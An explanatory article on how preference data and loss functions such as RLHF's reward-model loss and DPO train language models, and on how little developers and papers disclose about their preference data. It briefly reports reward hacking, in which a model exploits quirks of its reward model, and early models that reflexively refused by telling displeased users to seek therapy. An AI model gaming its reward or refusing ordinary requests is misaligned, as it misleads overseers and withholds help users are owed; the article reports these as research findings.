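# Why alignment research publishes loss functions but rarely its preference data

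## How preference data and a loss function together train a model

Developers make a language model useful partly by training it on preference data. Each record shows which of two or more answers to a prompt a person or another model judged better. A loss function, the formula that training minimises, determines how those records change the model. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to get AI systems to behave as people intend, publish many new loss functions but often don't release their preference data or describe how they made it, so outsiders struggle to tell whether the data or the loss function improved a given model.

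After training on a large part of the web, a language model continues whatever text it receives, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook, gives the example of a model that is given a question about the capital of France and continues with more questions, about Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, and the resulting SFT model replies to a question with an answer. But imitation only shows the model what one good answer looks like. Preference training also teaches it which of two passable answers people like better and what to avoid. People also find it far easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one.

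### One preference pair, from prompt to model

An SFT model can answer the same prompt in different ways because it draws each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. For example, if a user asks "How do I open my front door lock without the key?" twice, the model might give answer A, which explains how to use a pick and a tension wrench, the first time and answer B, which declines and recommends a locksmith, the second. A labeller, the person or model that judges the answers, reads both and prefers A. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer form a preference pair. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes its human data in this form. "Chosen" means only "better than the alternative". Both answers can be wrong, as Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook, and a model can still learn from the comparison.

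A judgement is a choice between two things, while training needs numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that assumes every answer has a hidden score and that the higher-scoring answer wins more often:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$. The reward $r(x,y)$ is an answer's score. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 for $y_1$ gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings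 used in chess.

Nobody knows the hidden scores, so developers train a reward model to estimate them. This is normally a copy of the SFT model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number instead of text. Its loss function is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ an average over that set, and $\phi$ the adjustable numbers inside the reward model. The loss is small when the reward model scores chosen answers well above rejected ones.

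Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then puts the reward model to work. The language model writes new answers to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The full objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

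The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable numbers $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how much the two models' output distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes that difference.

The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it was trained on. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested this at Anthropic by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then optimised a language model against one reward model and scored it with both. The two scores agreed for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the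 other, which suggests that the language model had begun to exploit quirks in that reward model's half of the data.

### Skipping the reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without a separate reward model. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best possible model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

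$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which makes the formula hard to use directly. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same $Z(x)$ term, so it cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$, the reward-model loss becomes the DPO loss:

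$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

where $h_\theta$ is short for

$$h_\theta(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction divides an answer's probability under the model in training by its probability under the frozen reference model. Its logarithm, the log-ratio, is positive if the answer has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that the drift penalty is still implicit in the use of the reference model.

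Suppose that in the lock example $\beta$ is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is +5 for answer A (the instructions) and −5 for answer B (the refusal). A log-ratio of +5 means the whole answer is about 148 times likelier than before, but in a 100-token answer each token is only about 5% likelier on average. With A as the chosen answer, the margin inside the logistic function is 0.1 × (5 − (−5)) = 1, and the loss is −log σ(1), or about 0.31.

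Swapping only the label, so that B is chosen and A rejected, changes the margin to −1 and the loss to about 1.31. It also reverses the direction of training, because DPO pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected one down for every pair. The push is weighted by σ(−margin), so it is stronger for pairs the model currently ranks incorrectly.

| Stage and label | Margin | Loss | Weight | Answer that training favours |
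|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, A chosen | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | A, the instructions |
| Start of training, B chosen | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | B, the refusal |
| Partway, A chosen | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | A, the instructions |
| Partway, B chosen | −1 | 1.31 | 0.73 | B, the refusal |

The formula is the same in all four rows, so the preference data determine which responses the model is trained to favour. The DPO loss itself does not favour instructions over refusals, or true answers over false ones. Its only reference to where the pairs came from is the symbol $\mathcal{D}$, which stands for the dataset.

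DPO rewards only the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. Lambert reports that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected answer's falling further. The lost probability shifts to other answers, possibly of kinds that appear in no pair.

### What goes into the data

Data construction, meaning all the choices that produce preference data, starts with the prompts. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) took most of their prompts from customers trying out earlier versions of the model. Nearly half (45.6%) were requests to generate text, and only 3.5% were classification tasks. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues gathered ordinary requests for a helpfulness dataset and, for another dataset, had workers try to provoke harmful replies (red-teaming). Models trained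 only on the helpfulness data were far easier to provoke into harmful replies than models trained on both.

Someone also has to decide which models write the answers. Bai and colleagues started with a single model, then used an early reward model to pick the best of (usually) 16 samples, and finally used RLHF models that they replaced roughly every week. In a controlled experiment, they did two training runs with identical settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One run used only data from the original model, and the other used an even mixture of all three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixture. The difference in answers may not be the only reason, though, because Bai and colleagues also mention that their pool of workers changed during the project and probably got better.

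Labellers often disagree. OpenAI screened its roughly 40 contractors, and they still agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers about 63% of the time. The choice of labellers can also affect the finished model. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to the same SFT model with 14 different datasets. Training on 2024 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares anonymous models, lowered the model's safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, while training on Anthropic's crowdworker data raised it to 93.1. The researchers suspect that Arena volunteers generally prefer more toxic answers. This is plausible, but the datasets also differed in their prompts and in the models that answered them.

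The labeller can also be a model. In *Constitutional AI*, Anthropic replaced human judgements of harmlessness with those of a language model working from written principles. Model labellers have their own biases. According to Lambert, GPT-4 is known to favour long answers and answers that resemble its own.

The labels also depend on the instructions workers receive. Anthropic told its red-teaming workers to pick the *more harmful* of two answers, to explore bad behaviour thoroughly. The resulting data contained plenty of guidance on what to avoid but almost none on how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request. At an earlier stage of the project, many of the models told users to seek therapy whenever the users expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to the labelling task, since a flat refusal was enough to score well on harmlessness, and they advise others to ask workers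 for the better answer instead. OpenAI's labellers faced a different conflict. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. In the lock example, that change alone could reverse the label.

Labellers can rank answers against each other or rate each one separately, and a rating can cover the whole answer or one aspect of it. UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a model does the rating, contains both kinds of score. Ivison and colleagues trained on 60,908 examples from the dataset with each kind. Using the average of the aspect scores instead of the overall score gave a modest improvement of 1.7 points on both truthfulness and instruction following.

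Ratings and rankings still must be converted into pairs. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers and used every possible pair, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. UltraFeedback paired the top-rated answer with a random lower-rated one. Some pairs can be made without a judge. Lambert describes asking a model for a poem about goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g", then asking again without that condition. The poem that meets the condition becomes the chosen answer. Training on such pairs makes a model better at following precise instructions, whether or not anyone thinks the chosen poem is better.

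The last step is filtering the data. Bai and colleagues let workers rate how strongly they preferred an answer, discarded the weakest preferences, and treated the rest as equal, so a fairly weak preference counted as much as a strong one. Ouyang and colleagues removed personal information from their training prompts so the model wouldn't learn customers' details, and allowed at most 200 prompts per customer so a few heavy users wouldn't dominate the dataset.

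### On-policy data

On-policy data are preference data whose answers come from the model being trained or a close relative. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model that acts.) The argument for using them follows from the DPO loss, which shifts probability between the answers in each pair. If a very different model wrote those answers, much of the training adjusts the probability of text that the model being trained would hardly ever produce, and its own typical mistakes may never appear among the rejected answers.

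Rafailov and colleagues designed DPO on the assumption that both answers in each comparison come from the reference model, and its standard procedure samples them that way. They expected people to break this assumption by reusing public datasets, which is cheaper than collecting new ones. When the SFT model behind a dataset is unavailable, they suggest first training a model on the chosen answers and using it as the reference model, which reduces the mismatch with the model that produced the data.

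Researchers have not settled how much it matters that preference data be on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained. The Allen Institute for AI supported the on-policy view with its 2024 model Tülu 3, mixing answers from the model in training with answers from a larger pool. A year later, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on chosen answers that all came from one outside model, Qwen 3 32B, and rejected answers that all came from a far smaller one, Qwen 3 0.6B. The theory behind this, Delta Learning, holds that the difference in quality between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. Lambert thinks on-policy data is important for RLHF but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

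### A short history

Learning from comparisons began with simulated robots and video games. Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of clips one to two seconds long and asked which looked better. They trained a reward model on the answers while training the agent to maximise the reward that model predicted. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which the researchers did not know how to specify by hand. To allow for careless labellers, they assumed a 10% chance that any given response was random.

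OpenAI researchers applied the approach to language models in 2019, and then to summarisation. InstructGPT made it the standard recipe in 2022. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless work followed within weeks. Its researchers released their helpfulness comparisons and hoped that such releases would become standard practice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT later that year, it said that it had used InstructGPT's methods with "slight differences in the data collection setup". In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) complained that developers had rarely released reward models or evaluated them rigorously.

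DPO appeared in May 2023, with experiments on models of up to 6 billion parameters. It caught on that autumn, after work on Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2 showed that it needed a lower learning rate, meaning smaller steps in training. Many variants followed, each changing part of the loss formula. IPO softens the target so that the model does not overfit to noisy labels. KTO uses thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single answers instead of pairs. ORPO drops the reference model and adds a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answer. SimPO averages over an answer's tokens so that length counts for less. Meanwhile, UltraFeedback, the dataset that had helped make DPO popular, was arguably still the best open preference dataset a year later.

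By 2026 preference training has become one stage among several, and reinforcement learning on tasks with automatically checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, takes up a growing share of the computing. Developers still widely use DPO and its variants because they are simple to run. Lambert reviews many of these variants and considers the choice between them far less important than the starting model and the data.

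## What papers and developers disclose about preference data

Developers can be open about preference data in three ways. They can describe the data, for instance by giving the number of comparisons and where the labellers live. They can release it, so that others can read the pairs and train on them. And they can explain how they built the dataset, from choosing prompts to filtering, well enough for someone else to collect a similar one. A developer can do one of these without the others. Meta, for example, has published detailed statistics on more than a million comparisons that it never released.

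How a preference dataset was constructed is the hardest part to document, because details that look minor can change the result. In Meta's *Llama 2* paper, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) mention that different annotation vendors led to markedly different model performance. They were describing example answers for supervised fine-tuning, but the same could easily be true of preference comparisons. If so, a developer that mentions human labellers without naming their supplier has left out something that affects the model.

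### Three early models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each documented an early model in some depth, and each was open about different things.

OpenAI went furthest in explaining what its labellers did. It published the final version of its InstructGPT labelling instructions. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what large developers have made public about their alignment work, found no other developer in its sample that had done this. OpenAI also described the labelling form, on which labellers gave each answer a quality score from 1 to 7 and flagged problems such as harmful advice or sexual content. They then ranked the answers, with ties allowed. OpenAI hired the 40 or so contractors through Upwork and Scale AI and chose them partly for how well they agreed with its own researchers. Of these contractors, 53% lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and three-quarters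 were under 35. The dataset covered roughly 51,000 prompts.

OpenAI released none of the comparisons. Outsiders can read how labellers were told to handle a question about opening a locked door, but they can't check which answers the labellers preferred. The only comparisons OpenAI has released come from two earlier projects, on summarisation and long-form question answering.

Anthropic released preference data in 2022 that, by Meta's count, contains 122,387 comparisons for helpfulness and 43,966 for harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers hoped such releases would become standard practice, but no other model family in Chalkidis's survey has a public preference dataset, and Anthropic has not made such releases standard practice either.

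Anthropic's account of how it made the data is good but incomplete. The researchers published excerpts from the instructions and screenshots of the interface, and said they mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. They recruited workers in the United States and picked the most prolific ones, without filtering them by how often they agreed with anyone. Another team could copy these steps but could not reproduce the answers, which came from Anthropic's own unreleased models. The public file also leaves out the workers' ratings of how strongly they preferred one answer over the other.

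That omission matters for Llama 2, where the contrast between loss and data is sharpest. Touvron and colleagues print the usual reward-model loss in full and then add a version of their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin $m$ is large if the labeller called the chosen answer "significantly better" and small if the two answers were close. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, the ordinary loss is 0.31. A margin of 1 (an illustrative value) raises the loss to 0.69, so training pushes the two scores further apart. Touvron and colleagues found that the margin made their helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better.

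A programmer could add this margin to existing training code in a line or two. Testing whether it helps requires comparisons rated by strength of preference. Meta collected such ratings but did not release them, and Anthropic's public pairs don't include them.

Meta did describe its comparisons at length:

- There were 1,418,091 of them, with an average of 3.9 turns of conversation and about 800 tokens per example.
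- Labellers wrote the prompt themselves and chose between answers from two different versions of the model.
- New comparisons arrived in weekly batches, and Meta gathered answers from its latest model before each new round of training.
- In the safety data, both answers were safe in 47% of pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. In the remaining 18%, only the preferred answer was safe. Meta left out any pair in which the labeller had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one.

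Touvron and colleagues report the reward model's accuracy by strength of preference. On Meta's helpfulness test data, it was 80.7% for "significantly better" pairs and 54.7% for pairs that labellers could barely tell apart. Meta disclosed less about the labellers themselves. Chalkidis found no figure for how many there were and nothing on their backgrounds. Meta described tests of grammar, reading and judgement on sensitive topics only for workers who wrote example answers, so it's unclear whether those who compared answers took them too.

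Meta also benefited from Anthropic's openness. It trained the Llama 2 safety reward model on all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons alongside its own.

### What developers have disclosed since

Chalkidis examined documents for six model families from five companies. Three were closed (OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini), and three were open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained model (Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen). Chalkidis asked ten questions about each family and graded the answers from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete enough to meet open-science standards).

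High-quality answers were available only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama. For later versions, the information declined sharply or stopped. Developers mostly documented how they used preference data in training, including the loss function. They gave much less detail on how they selected prompts, filtered the data, or chose and trained labellers. This comparison is the closest thing to a direct test of the claim that developers publish losses more readily than data, and it supports the claim. For half of the model families, developers did not explicitly state who had decided what the model should aim for.

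Gemma is an extreme example. Google said it based the reward function on the Bradley-Terry model. It wrote of the data, "We collected pairs of preferences from human raters", and Chalkidis found nothing about who the raters were, where the prompts came from, how many pairs there were or whether anyone filtered them. Alibaba described two rounds of DPO for Qwen 2. The first used a fixed dataset, and the second used new answers, from which a reward model picked the best and the worst. Alibaba did not describe the people who ranked answers for the fixed dataset.

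Gemini is an example of partial disclosure, as this table shows question by question. All the answers come from the reports on Gemini 1 and 1.5. Chalkidis found no suitable document for Gemini 2 and took nothing further from the report on Gemini 2.5.

| Chalkidis's question | What Google disclosed for Gemini |
|---|---|
| What are the objectives? | Creativity, factuality and safety, with a list of harmful content to avoid |
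| Who chose them? | The names of internal teams that review models, with no clear link to the choice of objectives |
| Which objective wins in a conflict? | "A particular focus on safety", with no rule for applying it |
| How do labellers give feedback? | They compare answers and also comment on single answers |
| Who are the labellers? | Google considers diversity for "certain" projects; nothing on screening or training |
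| Where do prompts come from? | Google aims to cover its safety policies and use cases |
| Does anyone filter the data? | No information |
| How much data is there? | No information |
| How does training use the data? | To train a reward model |
| Are the data public? | No |

Some of these answers would fit almost any developer. RLHF generally involves human raters comparing responses and a reward model learning from the comparisons, so a reader who already knew the method would learn very little about Gemini from these answers.

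OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed little about preference data in their later documents. For GPT-4, OpenAI mentioned collecting more comparisons for its reward models but didn't give a number. For GPT-5, it reported training the model to be less sycophantic and to follow its safety policies. For Claude 3, Anthropic said that it works with several companies that manage data workers, whose tasks include picking the better of two outputs. It made a similar statement for Claude 4. Meta gave more detail for Llama 3. Its labellers could edit the answer they preferred, which produced a ranking of three answers (edited, chosen, rejected), and Meta removed pairs whose answers were too alike. For Llama 4, it wrote only that it combined human data from vendors with synthetic data.

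Anthropic has been more open about its aims. It published a constitution for Claude, a list of principles that drew partly on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and later added a principle on respect for disability rights. (A new constitution replaced it in January 2026.) The list works a little like labelling instructions for the model that labels answers. But two teams could use the same principles and produce quite different preference pairs, depending on the prompts, the models that answer them and the model that judges the answers. Chalkidis found no information on the amount of preference data behind any Claude model after the first.

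The survey is a working paper in which one researcher graded the documents. It covers only what companies wrote, which may differ from what they did, and it ends in September 2025, before the current generation of models. It also leaves out DeepSeek, Mistral and Olmo. Olmo's omission matters most here because, without it, the survey has no open-recipe project to compare the companies with.

### When developers withhold the loss too

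*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about how their main models are made, released and used. The average score was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023.

The drop overstates how much companies changed. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 questions from scratch, kept only nine as they were and made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14 according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Without these four, the 2025 average would be about 49. Some of the decline is real, though. Wan and colleagues found cases where a company had stopped publishing information it had disclosed for an earlier edition. Companies also cooperated less. Of those contacted,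 30% agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Nvidia, which publishes human preference data under the name HelpSteer, was among those that declined.

Training data was among the weakest areas. Five questions about the data's properties match the three levels of openness quite well. They cover its size and composition (description), whether any third party has direct access to it (a weak form of release) and whether outsiders could replicate it from the description (construction). Companies earned 15% of these points on average, and eight of the 13 earned none. IBM earned all five, Writer earned two, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta each earned only the point for size.

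Companies did a little better on how they acquired their data, averaging 31%. In the 2025 edition, this category also includes the questions about data labour, which no longer has a separate score. They cover matters such as what instructions workers received, how much they earned and where they lived. Google and Meta scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. These scores cover all training data, most of which is text for the first stage of training. A company with a low score could therefore still be open about its preference data, although Chalkidis's findings suggest that large companies aren't.

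The Index also suggests that many developers don't publish their losses. Two of its questions cover whether a company has disclosed the stages of training and what the model learns to optimise at each stage. A clear general description is enough to pass, without a formula. Only about half of the companies passed, fewer than in earlier editions. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points for any question about how they built their models. Anthropic can't have earned any for stages or objectives, because it earned at most three of the 34 points in that part of the Index, and its 25% for data acquisition accounts for all three. Chalkidis found that the documents for Claude 4 and GPT-5 don't explain how the companies used human preference data, or whether they used any.

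The practice of publishing loss functions but not preference data best describes the frontier developers of 2022 and 2023. Some of them have since become secretive about both. Developers of open-weight models have disclosed more about their methods, and both Meta and Alibaba named DPO in their 2024 papers.

The Index doesn't seem to have a 2026 edition yet. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also notes that transparency fell in 2025, but it probably uses the same scores, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

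### What academic papers report

Nobody appears to have counted how often academic alignment papers describe or release their preference data. The best available evidence is indirect and comes from two audits from 2026, which measured how well language research papers in general report their use of human labellers. Neither singles out alignment papers or preference data. Both cover only computational linguistics conferences, leaving out machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS, where DPO appeared.

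The larger audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), covers any task that people did for a paper, including labelling a new dataset and rating a model's output. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract 26 kinds of information about 2,667 such tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They tested the model on 41 papers they had labelled by hand. It matched their final labels 79.9% of the time, and two human readers matched each other 79.2% of the time, so the automated figures are about as reliable as one human reader's.

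In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on human readers to check 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 against 20 criteria. In each paper, people judged longer texts written by a model, such as summaries, stories or dialogue. The judgements were used to evaluate models rather than train them, but the work is much like labelling preference data, and 22% of the papers used pairwise comparisons.

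| Detail | Kunilovskaya and colleagues (share of tasks) | Mei and colleagues (share of papers) |
|---|---|---|
| How many items people labelled | 86% | 85% |
| How many labellers there were | – | 77% |
| How the researchers recruited them | 90% (any strategy) | 35% (the platform) |
| Labelling guidelines | 34% (released) | about 50% (included) |
| Agreement between labellers | – | 46% |
| Pay | – | 29% |
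| Labellers' language proficiency | 24% | – |
| Training given to labellers | 19% | – |

The two audits seem to disagree on recruitment because they measured different things. Most authors mention that they used crowdworkers or students, but far fewer name the platform where they found them. Authors generally report the size of the job but omit details a reader would need to repeat it. In Mei and colleagues' sample, the median paper reported 7 of the 20 criteria, although the researchers expect 15 or 16 to apply to most studies. Only five papers reported more than 13. These counts include any mention of an item, however vague.

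Kunilovskaya and colleagues probably also overestimate how well papers report annotation. They found papers by searching titles and abstracts for words related to annotation, and authors who mention it there may report it more carefully. Both audits measure what authors wrote down, and some authors may have trained their labellers without saying so.

Reporting has improved, though more slowly of late. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that the share of relevant details reported for each task rose steadily from 2018 to 2021. In 2022, the computational linguistics conferences introduced a checklist for authors covering data, annotation and ethics. Reporting rose slightly that year and then grew more slowly than before. The checklist may have come too late to make much difference, since a similar one at NeurIPS in 2021 had already drawn attention to the problem. Mei and colleagues found that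 papers on long-form text are multiplying, but a smaller share of them use human judges. By their automated count, that share fell from 66% in 2023 to 44% in 2025 at the main annual conference, while judging by language models appeared to become more common.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that authors document human labelling much better when they use it to create a dataset than when they use it to evaluate a model. A paper that introduces a preference dataset belongs to the better-documented kind, but one that introduces a loss function often trains on an existing public dataset and has no data construction of its own to report. If its authors use human labellers at all, it may only be to show that people prefer the new model's answers, which is the less well-documented use of labelling.

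### What open projects release

Open-recipe projects come closest to full disclosure, but the preference labels they disclose come mostly from AI models. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. Lambert considers collecting human preferences well one of the most opaque parts of RLHF, and many new teams avoid the difficulty by using AI feedback.

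Lambert's claim covers only models released openly with both human comparisons and a full account of how people made them. Anthropic's 2022 comparisons don't count because Anthropic kept the model private, and the pairs released with Tülu and Olmo don't count if a model labelled them. Nvidia's HelpSteer series comes closest to an exception. Lambert describes its datasets as the largest recent human preference datasets released for models, but doesn't say what they lack. Lambert knows the field well but presents no systematic search, so a single overlooked project could prove the claim wrong. The claim does fit Chalkidis's survey, in which Anthropic's 2022 release is still the only one.

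Model-made data are also much easier to describe in full. Anyone can download the two Qwen models that wrote Olmo 3's chosen and rejected answers, and another team using the same prompts and settings could produce much the same pairs. An equally short description of human labellers wouldn't let another team repeat the work, because that team would have to hire different people.

The table below lists early and recent frontier models separately because their disclosures differ so much. It includes Meta and Alibaba among the frontier developers because they release their models but not the preference data. The percentages for academic papers come from the audits of language research in general.

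| | Loss | Data description | Data release | Construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic papers | Printed in full when it is the paper's contribution | Number of items in about 85% of cases; other details patchy | Not counted; many papers reuse public datasets | Guidelines released for 34% of labelling tasks |
| Open-recipe projects | Published with code | Published | Published, often with labels from models | Can be repeatable for model-made pairs; no complete case with human labels, according to Lambert |
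| Frontier developers, 2022–2023 | Published for InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 work and Llama 2 | Detailed for the same three; thin for Gemini | Anthropic's 2022 comparisons only | Partial; full labelling instructions only for InstructGPT |
| Frontier developers, 2024–2025 | DPO named for Llama 3 and Qwen 2; withheld for Claude 4 and GPT-5 | Mostly vague or missing; somewhat fuller for Llama 3 | None found | Fragments at most |

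## Why a new loss function is easier to publish than a new dataset

Most university groups have no trade secrets in their preference data, but they still have good reasons to write a paper about a new loss function instead of collecting new comparisons. A loss fits in one equation, can come with a theorem, and can be tested with existing code and data. Collecting human preference data requires money, labellers and supervision before there is anything to publish.

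### Two projects for a small group

A doctoral student who wants to improve on DPO could write a new loss and train with it on a public dataset, or keep DPO and collect 10,000 new human comparisons.

| | New loss, public data | 10,000 new human comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Computing, at roughly one GPU-hour per small training run | Labour, at roughly 830 hours of labelling |
| Work before the first result | Replace one function in existing code | Choose prompts and models, write and test instructions, recruit labellers, check their work |
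| Staff | One person can be enough | Labellers and someone to manage them |
| Ethics review | Usually none | Depends on the university and on what labellers must read |
| What a reviewer can check in an afternoon | The derivation, the code and perhaps a small run | About 50 pairs |
| How others use it | Add it to a training library and compare their own loss with it | Train on it, for as long as its answers resemble those of current models |

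Li (2026), the sole author of *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, did about 240 training runs on models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The runs took about 235 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, computing for the whole study would cost about $700. Li needed no labellers because the models generated their own preference pairs from 7,473 school mathematics problems. That estimate leaves out Li's own time, and larger models would cost far more.

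The labelling figure is based on five minutes per comparison, which seems reasonable given that Llama 2's comparisons averaged about 800 tokens, or around 600 words. At that rate, 10,000 comparisons would take one full-time worker five months, and each of the 44,000-comparison training sets in Anthropic's controlled experiment would take nearly two years. Having a second person label every pair to measure agreement doubles the work.

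Managing the work takes time too. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 19 practitioners for *The Grind for Good Data* about how they build datasets, and sorted their answers into six steps and 14 tasks. No two practitioners followed quite the same procedure, but they normally went through repeated rounds of revision and could not avoid checking data by hand. They worked on problems such as speech recognition and spotting factory defects. Preference data are probably no easier to build, since there is no correct answer to check a label against.

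A preference dataset is hard to review. A reviewer who reads fifty pairs from a dataset of 10,000 has seen 0.5% of it, and disagreeing with some of the labels doesn't necessarily mean they have found a fault, because even OpenAI's screened labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It is also almost impossible to tell from the finished file whether the labellers understood their instructions or rushed the last thousand pairs. A paper on a new loss function gives the reviewer something definite to approve, because they can check the algebra line by line, although correct algebra doesn't guarantee a better model.

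### One template, dozens of losses

New losses are also easy to invent, because many of them share a template. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, write it in a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_f = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[f(u)\big], \qquad u = \beta\,\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $u$ is the margin from the DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the chosen answer ahead of the rejected one. The function $f$ can be any formula that turns one number into another. Three choices of $f$ give three published methods. (SLiC, sequence likelihood calibration, is another loss from 2023.)

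| Method | $f(u)$ | Loss at $u=0$ | Loss at $u=1$ | Loss at $u=3$ | Effect of training at $u=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(u)$ | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.05 | Widens the gap slightly |
| IPO | $(u-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 | 4 | Narrows the gap |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-u)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | None |

Another $f$ gives another training method, and possibly another paper. The dataset $\mathcal{D}$ can stay the same throughout.

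OXRL gives an idea of how many methods researchers have produced. It implements 51 post-training algorithms, and adding one more requires only its loss function. The 51 include supervised fine-tuning and several forms of reinforcement learning, so they are not all DPO variants. Li tests 20 losses from the DPO family, counting DPO itself, and dates the other 19 to 2024, although IPO and SLiC were already circulating in 2023. These are only the methods that Li chose to implement, so the full number is higher. (None of the 19 significantly outperformed DPO in Li's experiments.)

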